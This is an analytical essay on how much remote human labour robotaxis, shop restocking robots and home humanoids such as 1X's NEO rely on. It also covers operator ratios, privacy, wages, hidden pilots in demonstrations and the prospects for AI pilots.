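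Waymo's other figures at least set an upper limit on the labour that remote help requires. With seventy agents on duty at all times, they work 11,760 hours a week, while the fleet provides more than 400,000 rides. Even if the agents were always busy, they would spend an average of less than 1.8 minutes on each ride. The fleet covers about 10 miles per ride, including empty trips, which would take a human driver half an hour at 20 miles an hour. Remote help therefore takes at most about 6 percent of the labour that driving would, though cleaning and repairing the cars takes people too. Particle News' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for US Robotaxis, Says Humans Don’t Drive* adds that, according to the company, the cars resolve most of their requests before a person responds.

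Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, gives some idea of an earlier stage. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said in November 2023 that staff were assisting its cars 2 to 4 percent of the time, with one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. At that rate, an assistant could handle at most 25 to 50 cars, so Cruise was assigning each assistant fewer cars than that limit, as expected from the arithmetic.

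### Shop robots with operators in Manila

Telexistence, a Tokyo company, has placed robots that restock drinks in the back rooms of more than 300 Japanese convenience stores since 2022. About 60 people at a partner company in Manila monitor the robots day and night. When a robot drops a can, a worker may put on a headset and steer the robot with joysticks to pick it up, according to Human Progress' *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run by Workers in the Philippines*.

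Outsource Accelerator reports that the robots falter about 4 percent of the time and that each operator manages up to 50 of them. These numbers are hard to reconcile if 4 percent means operating time, because one operator could then handle at most 25 robots. Staffing gives a more believable average. Sixty people who each work 40 hours a week provide about 14 operators on duty at any moment, or one for every 21 robots if each store has one robot.

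The service may not save much labour yet. The Robot Report says each robot replaces one to three hours of work a day, so 300 robots would replace 2,100 to 6,300 hours a week. If the 60 operators all work full time on these robots, they work 2,400 hours a week, and much of the financial benefit comes from paying people in Manila instead of Tokyo.

It is also unclear whether the robots have improved. An earlier article by NVIDIA, whose chips Telexistence uses, gave them a success rate above 98 percent for restocking drinks without help. That figure may not be comparable with the later 4 percent failure rate, because the first may be a share of drinks and the second a share of time.

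### A pilot for the laundry

1X sells its humanoid household robot, NEO, for $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) says owners can schedule a "1X Expert" to guide the robot through any chore it doesn't know, which completes the chore and helps NEO learn. On its first release, NEO could do only the most basic tasks alone, such as opening a door, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*. Heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* reports that 1X began full production in California in 2026 and planned to deliver the first robots to private customers by the end of that year. 1X hasn't published how often the robots need human help.

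1X's subscription makes financial sense only if its robots need little remote piloting or if that need shrinks quickly. The experts who pilot them work in the United States. If an expert costs 1X $25 an hour, 20 hours of piloting a month would use up the whole monthly fee, leaving nothing to pay for the robot.

Figure, a competitor, says its humanoids completed 56 percent of household trials without help in 30 unfamiliar homes, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. At that success rate, if a robot tried four such chores an hour and an operator needed five minutes to resolve each failure, one person could serve at most six robots. That would be much better than one pilot per robot, but far from Waymo's ratio.

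| Service | How often it needs help | Robots per operator on duty |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise robotaxis, 2023 | 2–4% of the time | 15–20 |
| Telexistence shop robots, 2025 | About 4% | About 21 on average; up to 50 claimed |
| Waymo robotaxis, February 2026 | Undisclosed | About 43 |
| NEO home robots, 2026 | Undisclosed | 1 during a piloted chore |

All the underlying figures come from the companies or their partners. The rows also cover different machines and jobs, so they don't form a trend.

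### Strangers in the house

A piloted home robot lets a company employee move a camera around somebody's home and handle things there. 1X has built in several safeguards. The owner has to schedule each session and grant the operator access, lights on the robot's head change colour while a person is in control, and software blurs people in the video. Owners can also mark rooms the robot must not enter. But SMARTmania points out that blurring faces doesn't hide letters left on the table, and that the robot can't clean a bathroom it isn't allowed to enter.

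Defenders compare the pilot to a housekeeper or plumber, who also sees the inside of the home, but a housekeeper can't be hacked and doesn't normally record the visit. Online critics quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* worry that the police could order an operator to search a home with the robot. 1X says it doesn't sell the data or build profiles from it, and that owners can opt out of helping to improve NEO.

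The opt-out protects customers' privacy, but it withholds recordings needed to make the robots autonomous. In Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*, 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, presents this as a choice, saying that the more data owners share, the better NEO can work. Companies that pilot robots in factories and stockrooms have much less of a problem, because recording a shelf of drinks doesn't invade anyone's privacy.

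### Hidden pilots and cheap ones

People were partly controlling Tesla's Optimus robots when they served drinks and chatted with guests at an event in October 2024, but Elon Musk didn't mention this on stage. *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* (钟, 2026) relays a Wired report that engineers had programmed or remotely controlled some of the movements in 1X's July 2026 demonstration of a new hand. A video with a hidden pilot misleads viewers about how well the robot's software can control it, even if the video is good evidence about the hand. Advertising the pilot as a feature, as 1X does with NEO, is more honest, and publishing how many minutes of operator time go into each hour of robot work would be better still.

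Remote labour also lets companies pay much less than local wages. Telexistence's operators earn $250 to $315 a month, about as much as Filipino call-centre agents. At 40 hours a week, that is less than $2 an hour. The founder of the company that employs them says few people in Japan want the work, and the job may be no worse for the operators than their local alternatives. But according to Holistic News' *AI Is Taking Cashier Jobs*, Telexistence announced in June 2025 that it was passing data from the operators' interventions to Physical Intelligence to fully automate their tasks. Employers could pay operators for this data as well as their time, since it keeps its value after the job is gone.

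Distance is also a problem when the work requires local knowledge. Waymo's agents abroad need a driving licence from their own country but not an American one. Markey's office reports that federal investigators found a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from an agent. It isn't known whether the agent was abroad. All the companies had assured the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

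### What if autonomy stalls?

Low operator wages could remove the incentive to make robots fully autonomous. At $315 a month each, 60 operators cost about $63 per store per month. A company would be unwise to spend tens of millions of dollars eliminating the last 4 percent of failures to save so little, unless it planned to have far more robots. As failures become rarer, operators also make fewer corrections for the robots to learn from, while the remaining problems are the hardest.

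An opinion article in The Robot Report accepts this possibility and recommends that 1X sell remote labour as the product, with workers miles away piloting robots in homes, hotels and care facilities. Børnich also thinks teleoperation will never disappear, according to Xataka's *Bern Bornich, CEO de 1X*. His example is piloting a humanoid at a remote industrial site instead of sending a technician.

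Selling remote labour could be a good business, and it would let people who can't travel do physical work. But it would do little for explosive growth scenarios. With one pilot per robot, a hundred million robots working around the clock would need 420 million pilots, allowing for shifts, and a pilot who takes twice as long as someone on site would get only half as much done. With one operator on duty per 20 robots, the same fleet would need about 21 million operators.

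### An AI in the operator's seat

An AI pilot would remove the shortage of operators, because a company could run another copy whenever a robot needed one. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* describes OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra teaching itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge with a robot arm, although its developers didn't design it to control robots. But employers pay operators to repeat a task hundreds of times a day for years, which the article warns is much harder than doing it once.

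The speed an AI pilot needs depends on how far the robot can safely move before a correction arrives:

longest response time = safe overshoot / speed

If the plug approaches at 10 millimetres a second and can overshoot by 2 millimetres, the controller has 0.2 seconds to respond, including the time to process the image. An AI running next to the robot would have almost no transmission delay, so it could take 0.7 seconds to respond and still match a person piloting from abroad. Large models that take two seconds to decide would have to slow the approach to 1 millimetre a second.

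AI will probably be useful for advising robots before it can pilot their every movement, because advice can be slower. If a robot has stopped for help choosing between three grips, a five-second wait does little harm. A smaller, faster policy would handle contact. If an AI could answer nine calls in ten correctly, one person could serve up to ten times as many robots, provided the remaining calls took no longer than before. The AI would also have to recognise which calls to leave to a person, since a confident wrong answer could be worse than a wait.

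### The trend to watch

The best measure of progress is operator minutes per hour of robot work, which is h × m. It should fall each year while the robots do the same jobs or harder ones, just as fast and with no more damage. Without those conditions, companies could improve the number by refusing difficult chores or leaving shop staff to pick up dropped cans.

Waymo's expansion offers an early test of whether the need for remote help falls over time. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) relays a report that the fleet had grown to about 4,000 cars by October 2026 and that the company wants 20,000 by the end of 2027. At February's ratio of agents to cars, the larger fleet would need about 470 agents on duty. If 150 were enough, even with the cars driving in more cities and worse weather, the need for help per car would be falling quickly.

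For general-purpose robots, the time it takes to learn a new job matters more. Embodied AI claims this takes about a month. If the tenth job at a factory needed an operator for two days, and the first job at the next factory needed one for a week, the robots would be gaining a general skill from the recordings. If every new job still took a month, piloting would be a good way to install robots, but people would have to repeat it for each job.
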